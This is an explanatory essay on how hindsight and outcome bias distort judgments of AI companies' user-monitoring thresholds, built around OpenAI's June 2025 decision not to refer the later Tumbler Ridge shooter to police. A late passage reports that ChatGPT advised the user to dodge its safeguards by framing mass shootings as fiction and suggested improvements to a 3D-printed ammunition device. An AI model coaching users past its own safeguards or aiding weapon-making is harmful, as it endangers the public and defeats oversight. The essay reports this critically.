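# Hindsight Bias in Judging AI Monitoring Thresholds After a Rare Catastrophe

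## What is a monitoring threshold, and what are hindsight bias and outcome bias?

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor how people use them. Software scans conversations for signs of danger, employees read some of what it flags, and in a small number of cases the company bans the user or goes to the police. The software and employees together form a monitor. A threshold is the level of assessed risk at which the company takes a given action, such as banning the user.

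Sometimes a monitor flags a person, the company does not report them, and they go on to kill someone. Journalists, judges, politicians and the company's own staff then look back at the threshold knowing the outcome. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how such knowledge changes people's view of earlier decisions, and they distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision look worse because it ended badly. Both are easier to recognize when it is clear what a monitor's operator decides.

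### One conversation, several thresholds

Suppose a man spends three evenings telling ChatGPT how furious he is at the manager who fired him. He asks for help with a short story in which an employee kills his boss, and on the third evening he asks what time offices in his city usually empty out. He may be an amateur writer with a grudge, or he may be planning an attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for handling such a conversation.

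Monitoring begins with automated scoring. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories) alongside blocklists and other tools. A classifier typically gives a score for each kind of danger, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score that triggers a flag. A flag is an automated mark that sends a conversation or account to human review. A developer who was checking images with OpenAI's moderation tool posted the raw output on the company's forum, under the title *Understanding category_scores moderation values*. The tool had flagged one image that scored about 0.35 for violence. The developer considered any score under 50% low, but whether a score is low depends on OpenAI's threshold, which was evidently no higher than 0.35.

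Conversations can also reach reviewers without a score, because OpenAI accepts reports from users and outsiders (OpenAI, *Transparency & content moderation*).

If the man's conversation triggers a flag, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages along with the rest of the conversation and any pattern in his earlier use. The short story may look quite different in that context. The reviewer can dismiss the case as low risk, find that the man broke the rules, or pass it on for closer investigation.

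Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), a user who breaks or circumvents the rules may lose access, even if nobody at the company believes the user is about to hurt anyone. Such a ban depends mostly on what the user has typed, whereas a referral, which is a report to the police, depends mostly on what the user is likely to do next. Investigators assess a limited set of cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company can rewrite this test. In 2025, Futurism quoted an earlier version, under which OpenAI "may refer" a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

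In October 2026 OpenAI announced some milder actions. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Each action needs its own threshold.

A complaint that "the threshold was too high" can therefore be about any of several choices. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologizing to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police to an account "that was banned in June". The account had crossed the threshold for a ban but not the one for referral to police.

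The order of the steps matters too. Reviewers read only conversations that are flagged or reported, so a looser rule for referrals has no effect on the rest. Lowering the threshold for flags gives reviewers more to read but doesn't change what they do with a case after reading it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any one action can have four results. For referral they are these:

| | The user was dangerous | The user was harmless |
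|---|---|---|
| **The company referred the user** | Hit | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The company did not refer the user** | Miss (false negative) | Correct dismissal |

The labels apply to each action separately, so one person's case can have more than one. If the fired man was planning an attack, and the company banned him but did not tell the police, his case is a hit for the ban and a miss for the referral. On the day of the decision, nobody at the company knows whether he is planning an attack.

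The number of cases in each column depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous cases are in the whole monitored population. Among the general public who use a chatbot, people planning a killing are extremely rare. This lowers the positive predictive value, the share of referred cases that are truly dangerous. A police officer who receives a referral wants to know this value, but it is easy to confuse with the share of dangerous users whom the monitor catches. A monitor could catch nearly all dangerous users and still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless users are so numerous that a tiny fraction of them can outnumber all the dangerous ones.

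Positive predictive value thus depends on both the population and the threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gave figures from early users. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures do not contradict each other, because the two companies have different customers, fal counted only high-confidence flags, and a ban is a different measure from a reviewer's confirmation. Anyone who quotes a positive predictive value should state the population, threshold and standard of proof behind it.

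The public has much less information about police referrals. OpenAI disclosed that it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company did not say how many users or conversations these came from, or how many led to arrests or charges. Outsiders can't calculate the base rate or the positive predictive value from the count alone. OpenAI linked to two news reports about individual cases, but even if both referrals were correct, the public can't tell how many of the others were.

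### Why a lower threshold has a price

If all the monitored conversations are ranked by assessed risk, the threshold is the point in the ranking above which conversations are flagged. When the company lowers it, every conversation between the old point and the new one is flagged too. Some of those users are dangerous and the rest are harmless, so misses fall and false alarms rise. The company cannot pick out only the dangerous users in that range, because its monitor has rated them about the same as the harmless ones. Decision theory has a formula for the separate question of how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

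None of this applies if the monitor itself improves, because a better monitor changes the order of the row. For example, OpenAI estimated, according to Newsroom America, that the new image classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse. Raising the old tool's threshold would also have cut the number of flags, but the tool would normally have missed some abusive images that it had been finding.

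### What a critic may be judging

When people say after a tragedy that the company got it wrong, they may mean that it chose a bad threshold, that employees misapplied the threshold in that case, or that the monitor was poor at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. Each accusation requires different evidence.

A policy such as "Refer only when the harm is imminent" applies to every account the company looks at, so a critic who wants a looser rule has to say how it would have affected all the other accounts, including the ones that never made the news. Even if the rule is sensible, a reviewer may have misapplied it to a particular file by skimming the conversation or misreading a plan as fiction. Checking for such a mistake requires comparing the file with the rule, and the other accounts matter mainly as examples of how reviewers usually interpret the rule.

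The monitor's ability is a separate matter, and good staff with a good rule cannot make up for all of its faults. OpenAI's published test results for its image classifier showed that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, warned that abuse of Black children could more often go undetected as a result. A lower threshold for all images would catch more of these cases and add false alarms in every group, but the classifier would still be worse at recognizing abuse in some images than in others, because the fault is in how it scores them. The policy still depends on the monitor's ability, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that organizations need published error rates to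 decide where to set a threshold and when to bring in human reviewers.

In practice, it can be hard to separate a policy from its application. OpenAI calls its referral criteria "flexible" because a user may be dangerous without stating a target, a means and a time. That seems reasonable, but the more discretion the written rule leaves, the more the real threshold depends on the reviewer's judgment, and the harder it is to tell afterwards whether the reviewer followed the rule.

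### Judging with and without the ending

A judgment is ex ante if it rests on what people knew before the outcome, and ex post if the judge also uses the outcome. The psychologists Roese and Vohs (2012) argue in *Hindsight Bias* that ex post knowledge is appropriate for present actions and future plans, but leads to error when people use it to grade someone who could not have had it. In one of their examples, a manager hires an applicant with solid credentials and good recommendations, but the new employee does poorly and loses the job within about a year. Senior management reviews the hiring, decides that the manager should have noticed "warning signs", and gives her a poor evaluation. The firm may well have learned something about how to hire, but whether the manager chose badly depends on how the applicant looked at the time, compared with applicants with similar files who turned out fine.

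An ex ante judgment considers what the decider could reasonably have found out as well as what the decider knew, so it isn't necessarily lenient. A reviewer who had the fired man's whole conversation on the screen but read only the flagged line can be faulted for not reading the rest.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was after learning that it happened. Roese and Vohs give the example of a voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama about a 60% chance of winning the presidency but, after he won, believes that his chance in August was at least 80%. They divide the bias into misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that the event was bound to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. An outside critic of a monitor usually made no forecast to misremember, but can still hold the other two beliefs.

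Outcome bias is rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even though the decision-maker had the same information whatever the outcome. The idea goes back to Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). Aiyer, Kam and colleagues write in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) that an unbiased judge would use only the information the decision-maker had at the time.

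A garden wedding illustrates the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. The morning forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, the couple decide not to rent a tent, and it pours. An uncle says that anyone could have seen it coming and that the chance must have been at least even. This is hindsight bias, because knowing that it rained has raised his estimate of how likely rain was beforehand. A cousin who has seen the forecast agrees that 10% was right but calls the decision foolish, although she would have called it sensible if it had stayed dry. Her judgment shows outcome bias, since it depends on how the decision turned out. Showing the uncle the forecast might change his mind, but the cousin has already taken it into account.

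The bride's mother, meanwhile, had argued at breakfast that a tent was cheap and that even a 10% risk of rain was too much. Her criticism may be right or wrong, but it shows neither bias, because she made the same argument before the rain and would have stood by it if the day had stayed dry.

Researchers disagree about how closely the two biases are connected. On an older view, outcome bias works partly through hindsight bias, because a bad outcome makes the risk look larger and the larger risk makes the decision look worse. *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, traces this view to Baron and Hershey, but its subtitle describes the two effects as independent. Either way, one person can easily show both biases.

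After a killing, critics can react in the same ways as the wedding guests. One reads the fired man's messages and thinks they clearly showed that he would attack. Another admits that the messages looked like many other angry conversations but still condemns the decision not to refer him. A third thinks the company should refer every such conversation, accepts the false alarms that would result, and would have said the same if the man had gone home and finished his story.

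## What did OpenAI decide before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and how was it judged afterwards?

In June 2025 OpenAI faced a real case much like the fired man's. A ChatGPT user in Canada had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned her account but did not report her to the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. Almost everyone who has publicly judged the June decision did so after the attack, so it is important to keep track of who knew what and when.

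### June 2025: the flag, the review and the ban

The police knew of the user before OpenAI did. Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, reported that officers went to her home in 2023 because she had taken hallucinogenic mushrooms and set a fire. At some point police also seized guns that were kept there. The household later got them back, but authorities said she used other guns in the attack. She also had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalization. The magazine pointed out that a chatbot company probably knows nothing about a user beyond what happens on its own platform.

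OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described this process in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to one of the later lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If that phrase is simply the name of a category in OpenAI's software, it may not mean that the user was planning violence, because a thriller writer's plot outline might get the same label.

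About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and management decided against it. The Wall Street Journal broke this story after the attack, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarizes it. Christian, in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, writes that employees "urged" leaders to warn the police, which suggests less disagreement among the staff than "debated" does. OpenAI confirmed to reporters that it had detected and banned the account without a referral, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), and that it had considered alerting the police, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

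O'Leary explains that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". A case can fail that test because reviewers think the user is only fantasizing, or because they believe the danger is real but see no sign that it is close. O'Leary does not specify which it was.

Defending OpenAI by arguing that the attack came eight months later, and so cannot have been imminent in June, relies on the outcome just as much as the critics' arguments do. The reviewers would have seen exactly the same file if the user had attacked a week after the ban.

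A fair ex ante judgment also has to consider what OpenAI had recently learned about other attackers. Mother Jones describes two cases from 2025. In January, a military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT for feedback on explosives. In April, after a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI found an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and told the police. By June, people at OpenAI had good reason to know that some attackers consult ChatGPT. But they could infer very little from two attackers among hundreds of millions of users about how many people write about shootings and never hurt anyone.

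### From the ban to the letter

After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account and kept using the service. OpenAI says it found out only after the attack. OpenAI had not told the police about the June review. In the months before the shooting, the police knew her history but did not have the chats OpenAI held, and OpenAI did not have that history.

On February 10 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The B.C. government (2026) put the number of wounded at 27.

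OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, two days later. After the shooter's name became public, the company found her second account and handed that over too. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return. The system did not catch her in time, a failure of detection that a looser rule for referrals would not have fixed.

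The public learned of the June decision around February 20, when the Wall Street Journal's report appeared. The RCMP confirmed around the same time that OpenAI had been in touch with its investigators (The Canadian Press, 2026). On February 24, OpenAI's representatives met Solomon and three other federal ministers. O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

### What the February letter shows

O'Leary describes the June decision as based on "what we could see at that time". That is the right basis for judging it, but the description leaves out how much the reviewers looked at. If they had the whole history available but read only the flagged messages, they based the decision on less than they could see.

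She then writes that "several months ago" OpenAI worked with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria for referrals. It has also made the criteria "flexible" when a target, means or time is missing, which suggests that the older criteria relied fairly heavily on those details.

The date of the change matters. O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the attack, so work done several months earlier cannot have been a response to it. If OpenAI's staff decided in, say, the fall of 2025 that the criteria were too rigid, they did so without knowing what this user would do. Their decision would then be the best evidence in the letter that the June threshold was too high. But O'Leary gives no date for the change. The words "several months ago" appear in the sentence about consulting experts, and the looser criteria may have taken effect later.

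Even if the looser criteria were in force before February 10, that would not prove that the old ones were unreasonable. People often improve defensible rules, and negligence law has a rule about treating later precautions as proof of earlier fault. But an early date would be awkward for OpenAI, because employees could have applied the looser criteria to accounts that the company had already banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't mention whether anyone did.

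O'Leary claims that under the new protocol "we would refer the account banned in June 2025" if OpenAI discovered it today. Whoever compared the file with the new criteria knew that the user had gone on to kill eight people, so the comparison is not a fair test. The flexibility of the criteria makes the problem worse. A reviewer can check for a named target or a date without being much influenced by knowing the outcome, but judging a "potential risk of imminent violence" requires an estimate, and hindsight bias distorts estimates. OpenAI could have mixed a disguised version of the file with others from the same month and asked reviewers who did not recognize it which users they would refer. O'Leary describes no such exercise.

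OpenAI had an obvious motive for claiming that these same conversations deserve a call to the police, since ministers wanted to hear that the company had fixed the problem. But the claim is hard to dismiss as mere public relations, because the families' lawyers can use it against the company.

If the claim is right, the new criteria would catch this user, and the June account would be a marginal referral, meaning a case that OpenAI refers only because it lowered the threshold. To judge whether the new criteria are better overall, we would also need to know how many other accounts fall into the same range and how many of their users are harmless.

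O'Leary also promises to keep strengthening the criteria "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy and the Canadian context". Roese and Vohs would not object in principle, because the promise concerns future cases. But it doesn't fit well with the previous claim, because if the criteria already catch this account, missing it in 2025 is no reason to broaden them again. The attack may have taught OpenAI other things, such as how easily a violent user gets around a ban, and O'Leary commits the company to finding returning users more reliably. She also commits it to reviewing the thresholds for automated flags periodically. Lower thresholds could help detect someone like the shooter on her second account, but they would have made no difference to the first, which the software had flagged.

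### How the wording of the test changed

The phrase "credible and imminent planning" comes from a letter written after the attack, and OpenAI's published policies put the test differently.

| Text | Wording | Had the attack happened? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy of August 2025, quoted by Mother Jones | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | No |
| O’Leary on the decision of June 2025 | "credible and imminent planning" | Yes |
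| O’Leary on the criteria in February 2026 | "imminent and credible risk" | Yes |
| OpenAI's policy of April 2026 | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Yes |

The shift from "planning" to "risk" in O'Leary's letter may be a real loosening, because reviewers can look for planning in a conversation, whereas judging risk requires them to estimate what a person will do. But "planning" may be O'Leary's paraphrase, since the August 2025 policy, published two months after the ban, uses "threat" where she uses "planning". The wording that reviewers used in June 2025 would settle this.

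In August 2025 OpenAI said it "may refer" cases to law enforcement. By April 2026 it had changed this to "we notify law enforcement", which is closer to a promise. The April policy also covers the problem of the second account. When OpenAI bans someone, it may now ban the person's other accounts and take steps to stop them from opening new ones. The person can appeal.

### What politicians and Altman said

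In February, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that "from the outside" it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the deaths. He added that he was angry and "trying hard not to rush to judgment". Eby also called for a national threshold for reporting flagged users to the police, and his government later asked for "clear reporting thresholds" across Canada (B.C. government, 2026). Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, said he had told OpenAI to bring in new safety rules, according to Fortune (2026).

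Altman apologized to the town in April, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Both men were responding to an enormous loss, and neither statement settles whether the June decision was wrong. A person can be deeply sorry that a decision led to deaths and still think it was reasonable on the information available, so Altman's apology doesn't show whether he thinks his staff made a mistake.

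The province's language was much firmer by September 2. In a statement from the B.C. government (2026), Attorney General Niki Sharma accused OpenAI of a "documented failure to notify law enforcement regarding explicit, flagged threats". The lack of a referral is well documented, but whether it was a failure depends on what OpenAI ought to have done. The phrase "explicit, flagged threats" also goes further than earlier reports, which described "scenarios" of gun violence. Sharma's basis for the word "explicit" is unclear, because OpenAI had refused the province's request for the chats. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that she acknowledged the refusal on September 21.

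At the same news conference, Sharma said the conversation was "so alarming that it triggered an internal review". The review is weak evidence of alarm, because any flag leads to human review. The discussion among a dozen employees is better evidence, assuming most flagged accounts do not get such a discussion.

### What the lawsuits claim

The parents of a girl whom the shooter critically wounded sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that the company knew the shooter was planning a mass attack. In April, the families of seven people killed or injured sued in the United States over the failure to notify the police, and accused OpenAI and Altman of aiding and abetting the shooting. Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more suits on September 2. Eby blamed these suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, a decision he called inexcusable and disgraceful,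 according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. Its central claim is negligence in failing to warn the police, and the province's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". California's courts decided in the Tarasoff case that psychotherapists can have a duty to warn, and the suit raises the question of whether a chatbot company has one too.

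A report to police might have prevented the attack. Officers who already knew about the fire, the guns and the hospitalization might have taken a report about violent chats very seriously, and it would have combined what police knew with what OpenAI knew. Threat assessment teams, which include mental health and police experts, exist largely to connect such information. But Mother Jones concluded that it is difficult to know whether a report would have prevented the attack, since the chats were far from the first warning sign. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine that police often fail to react appropriately to the reports they get.

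Courts may have to decide what a call to the police would have achieved, but their answer would not settle whether OpenAI chose well. A company that ignores a plain threat has behaved badly even if the police would have ignored it too. And a call that would have saved eight lives might still have looked unjustified in June if the file closely resembled hundreds of harmless ones.

The suits also concern ChatGPT's replies to the user, which Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge handling the cases, called "a central issue". OpenAI could therefore lose over those replies even if a jury considered the decision not to call the police reasonable. Anyone who cites a future verdict as proof that the threshold was wrong will need to check which claim the plaintiffs won.

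### Did leadership overrule the reviewers?

The allegation that would matter most, if true, is that trained reviewers wanted to call the police and executives stopped them. Some parts of it are better supported than others.

OpenAI acknowledges considering a referral and deciding against it. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff discussed a referral and management decided against it. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP. Their September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone under him "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe this but lack first-hand knowledge of it. British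 Columbia likewise alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected the review team's advice. As of late September, no court had tested these allegations.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that politics or public relations played any part. In the statement Bond quotes, however, he does not deny that investigators recommended a referral or that someone senior turned it down. Lehane's role is therefore disputed, but the Journal's reporting gives reasonable support to the more modest claim that some employees argued for a referral without success.

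The plaintiffs' account and O'Leary's could both be accurate. OpenAI's test required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The investigators may have found the threat credible, as the plaintiffs allege, and whoever made the decision may have concluded that it was not imminent. If so, the dispute is mostly about whether the rule should have required imminence, and much less about whether an executive ignored the rule.

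What employees thought in June 2025 matters because the attack had not yet happened. If an investigator wrote "we should call the police" that month, hindsight bias cannot explain the recommendation. Employees who spoke to reporters or lawyers after the attack may, like the voter in Roese and Vohs's example, remember being more confident than they were, so emails and case notes from June would be much better evidence than anyone's recollection. But if the same investigators also recommended referrals in many cases that came to nothing, their recommendation in this case is weaker evidence that it stood out.

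### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI mainly argues that what it could see of the account did not meet its threshold. It has also defended having a demanding threshold. O'Leary stresses the privacy of the "vast majority" of users, who do nothing wrong. According to Mother Jones, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the company also wanted to spare people and their families the distress of unnecessary police involvement. German, who worked for years as a civil liberties advocate, agrees that "this kind of monitoring produces lots of false alarms", but he thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm.

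These harms are real, and OpenAI had cited privacy before the shooting, when its August 2025 policy gave it as the reason for not referring users who were at risk of harming only themselves. But OpenAI has not shown how it weighed the harms. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organizations often "talk themselves out of" reporting because they dwell on the harm of a wrongful report, and then have a documented concern on file if the person kills someone. This may have happened at OpenAI, but the source was describing a general pattern and claimed no inside knowledge of the June discussion.

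Criticism of the ban itself seems stronger, because it does not depend on knowing that the shooting happened. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought that OpenAI was trying to limit its corporate risk by cutting ties with the user and leaving her to find another chatbot. A company that bans someone without telling anybody can no longer see what that person does next. OpenAI could have foreseen this in June 2025, since threat assessment professionals often see people work around bans. Still, calling the police is only one of several remedies this criticism supports. Another is watching more closely for new accounts.

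In court, OpenAI has so far argued mainly about where the trials should take place. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company moved to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. OpenAI points out that the witnesses and records are there, and that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. In doing so, it also reminds the court that other institutions had dealings with the shooter. Sharma replied that it was in the United States that OpenAI decided not to report the shooter.

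### What remains unpublished

On December 3, 2026, Judge Corley ruled that most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations must be made public. OpenAI had asked the court to keep them sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the continuing RCMP investigation, among other things. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She ordered the release for December 8, excluding conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

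Some of the contents are already known. In the fall, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction or hypotheticals. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot's advice to "just be clever about it." The magazine's sources also said that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the user had 3D-printed and later suggested how to make it work better.

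Anyone who reads the logs should sort them by date and account before judging the June decision. If the user talked before the ban about disguising her questions as fiction, and reviewers saw that exchange, they had a strong reason to doubt that her violent scenarios were only stories. If the exchange took place later, on the second account, it could not have influenced them. The relevance of the ammunition device also depends on when and on which account it came up. The chats will probably look like a steady progression toward the attack to someone who reads them all in one sitting, which nobody at OpenAI did in June.

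The chats will not fill all the gaps. OpenAI has not published:

- the referral criteria that its reviewers were using in June 2025, or the date on which it loosened them
- the notes and messages from the staff discussion, which could show who recommended what and who made the decision
- whether its software ever flagged the second account, and if so what happened to the flag
- how many similar accounts its staff reviewed around the same time, how many they referred, and what is known about those users since

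Outsiders cannot easily get this information. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

The number of similar accounts could help either side. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, on the website of the families' law firm, Edelson, says the firm has asked OpenAI how many other situations like this the company knew of and "decided to bury". If there were only a few, the June account stood out, and OpenAI will struggle to explain why it did not call the police. But if there were thousands, and nearly all of those users have harmed nobody, the reviewers saw an account that resembled many harmless ones.

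## How strongly does knowing the outcome change people's judgment?

The critics of OpenAI's June decision already know about the deaths, so we can't observe how they would judge it without that knowledge. Psychologists get around this problem by giving the same story to separate groups of people and telling only some groups how it ended. If the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their answers comes from knowing the outcome.

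### One war with four endings

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they probably didn't know. One was about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains.

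Each student estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what really happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate among students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
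| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but the estimates rose for whichever ending Fischhoff supplied. He found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and with two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who were not told one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only 2.1% of those told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the proportional effect was larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

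The students also rated how relevant each detail was on a seven-point scale. In one group, those who believed the British had won gave an average rating of 5.78 to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11. The fired man's question about when offices empty out is a similar detail, because it looks like research for a short story if he goes home and like reconnaissance if he attacks.

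These shifts may be reasonable, since someone who learns who won a war has learned something about the two armies, and Fischhoff accepts that nobody can prove an estimate about a unique event wrong. So he designed two further experiments in which there was a right answer. He gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The right answer was whatever students without an ending had said. The 80 students still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average, only slightly less than the earlier shift of 10.8 points.

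Another 94 students guessed the estimates that fellow students had made without knowing the ending. Of these 94, those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who did not. The students who knew an ending were in much the same position as a critic who says OpenAI's reviewers must have seen the danger.

The experiment with 80 students has a weak comparison group, because Fischhoff reused answers from his first experiment instead of collecting new ones, and some came from students at a different university. The effect was also inconsistent. For the war in Nepal, students who were told of a British victory and tried to ignore it put its probability at 29.8%, against 29.4% for students who weren't told the outcome. Fischhoff attributes this to chance.

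Fischhoff's results are also a poor guide to very rare events. The least likely outcome in his materials had a starting estimate of 6.3%, and the chance that an angry chatbot user will commit murder is far smaller. If knowing the outcome only doubled the odds, a risk of one in ten thousand would look like two in ten thousand, which nobody would call an obvious threat. A critic who calls it obvious may have a much larger bias than Fischhoff's students, or may have noticed something in the file that really was alarming.

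### One decision with a good or a bad ending

Baron and Hershey asked people to grade decisions, which Fischhoff's experiments had not done. They fixed the probabilities in advance so that hindsight bias could not explain the result. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead.

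Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of thinking behind this decision from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

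Baron and Hershey then used a scale from -30 to 30 and a wider range of decisions:

| Decision | Rating after a good ending | Rating after a bad ending |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor chooses the heart operation | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| A doctor orders a cancer test that cannot change the treatment | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| A doctor skips that test | -1.0 | -9.3 |
| A man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 | 7.5 | -6.5 |

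The skipped test is the closest of these to a decision not to call the police. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women like her, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test positive, as would 190 of the 950 who are healthy. A positive result would therefore mean a 17% chance of cancer (40 out of 230), still below the threshold. Since the X-ray is costly and carries some risk, the doctor is right to skip it.

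The students disliked the decision to skip the test even when the woman turned out to be healthy, and they disliked it much more when she had cancer. They rated ordering the useless test far higher, whatever the outcome. That should worry anyone who has to defend a correct decision to do nothing. The effect of the outcome is less certain, though, because when Baron and Hershey gave the same case to 29 other students, the average rating for skipping the test was -10.5 after the good outcome and -11.0 after the bad one.

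For the gambles, Baron and Hershey told the students to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the man knew nothing they didn't. This rules out the usual defense of judging by results, which is that the decision-maker should have investigated further. Students still rated the gamble 14 points lower when it failed. The result changed their ratings even when it didn't affect the man. If he took the certain $200, they rated his choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

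In another experiment, students rewarded a weaker decision because it ended well. The 111 students imagined that a classmate was betting for both of them on the color of a card. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switched to an ordinary deck for the second draw. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a losing card suggests that the unknown deck has more cards of the losing color. But when the classmate lost both draws, 3 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 12 became less willing. When the classmate won both, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

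People let the outcome influence their judgment even when they believed it shouldn't count. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight participants about this, and seven agreed that they should ignore the outcome. Four thought they had ignored it, but all four had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

### How large are the effects?

Researchers often express a difference between two groups as Cohen's d, which is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group differ from one another. If d is 0.39 and the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

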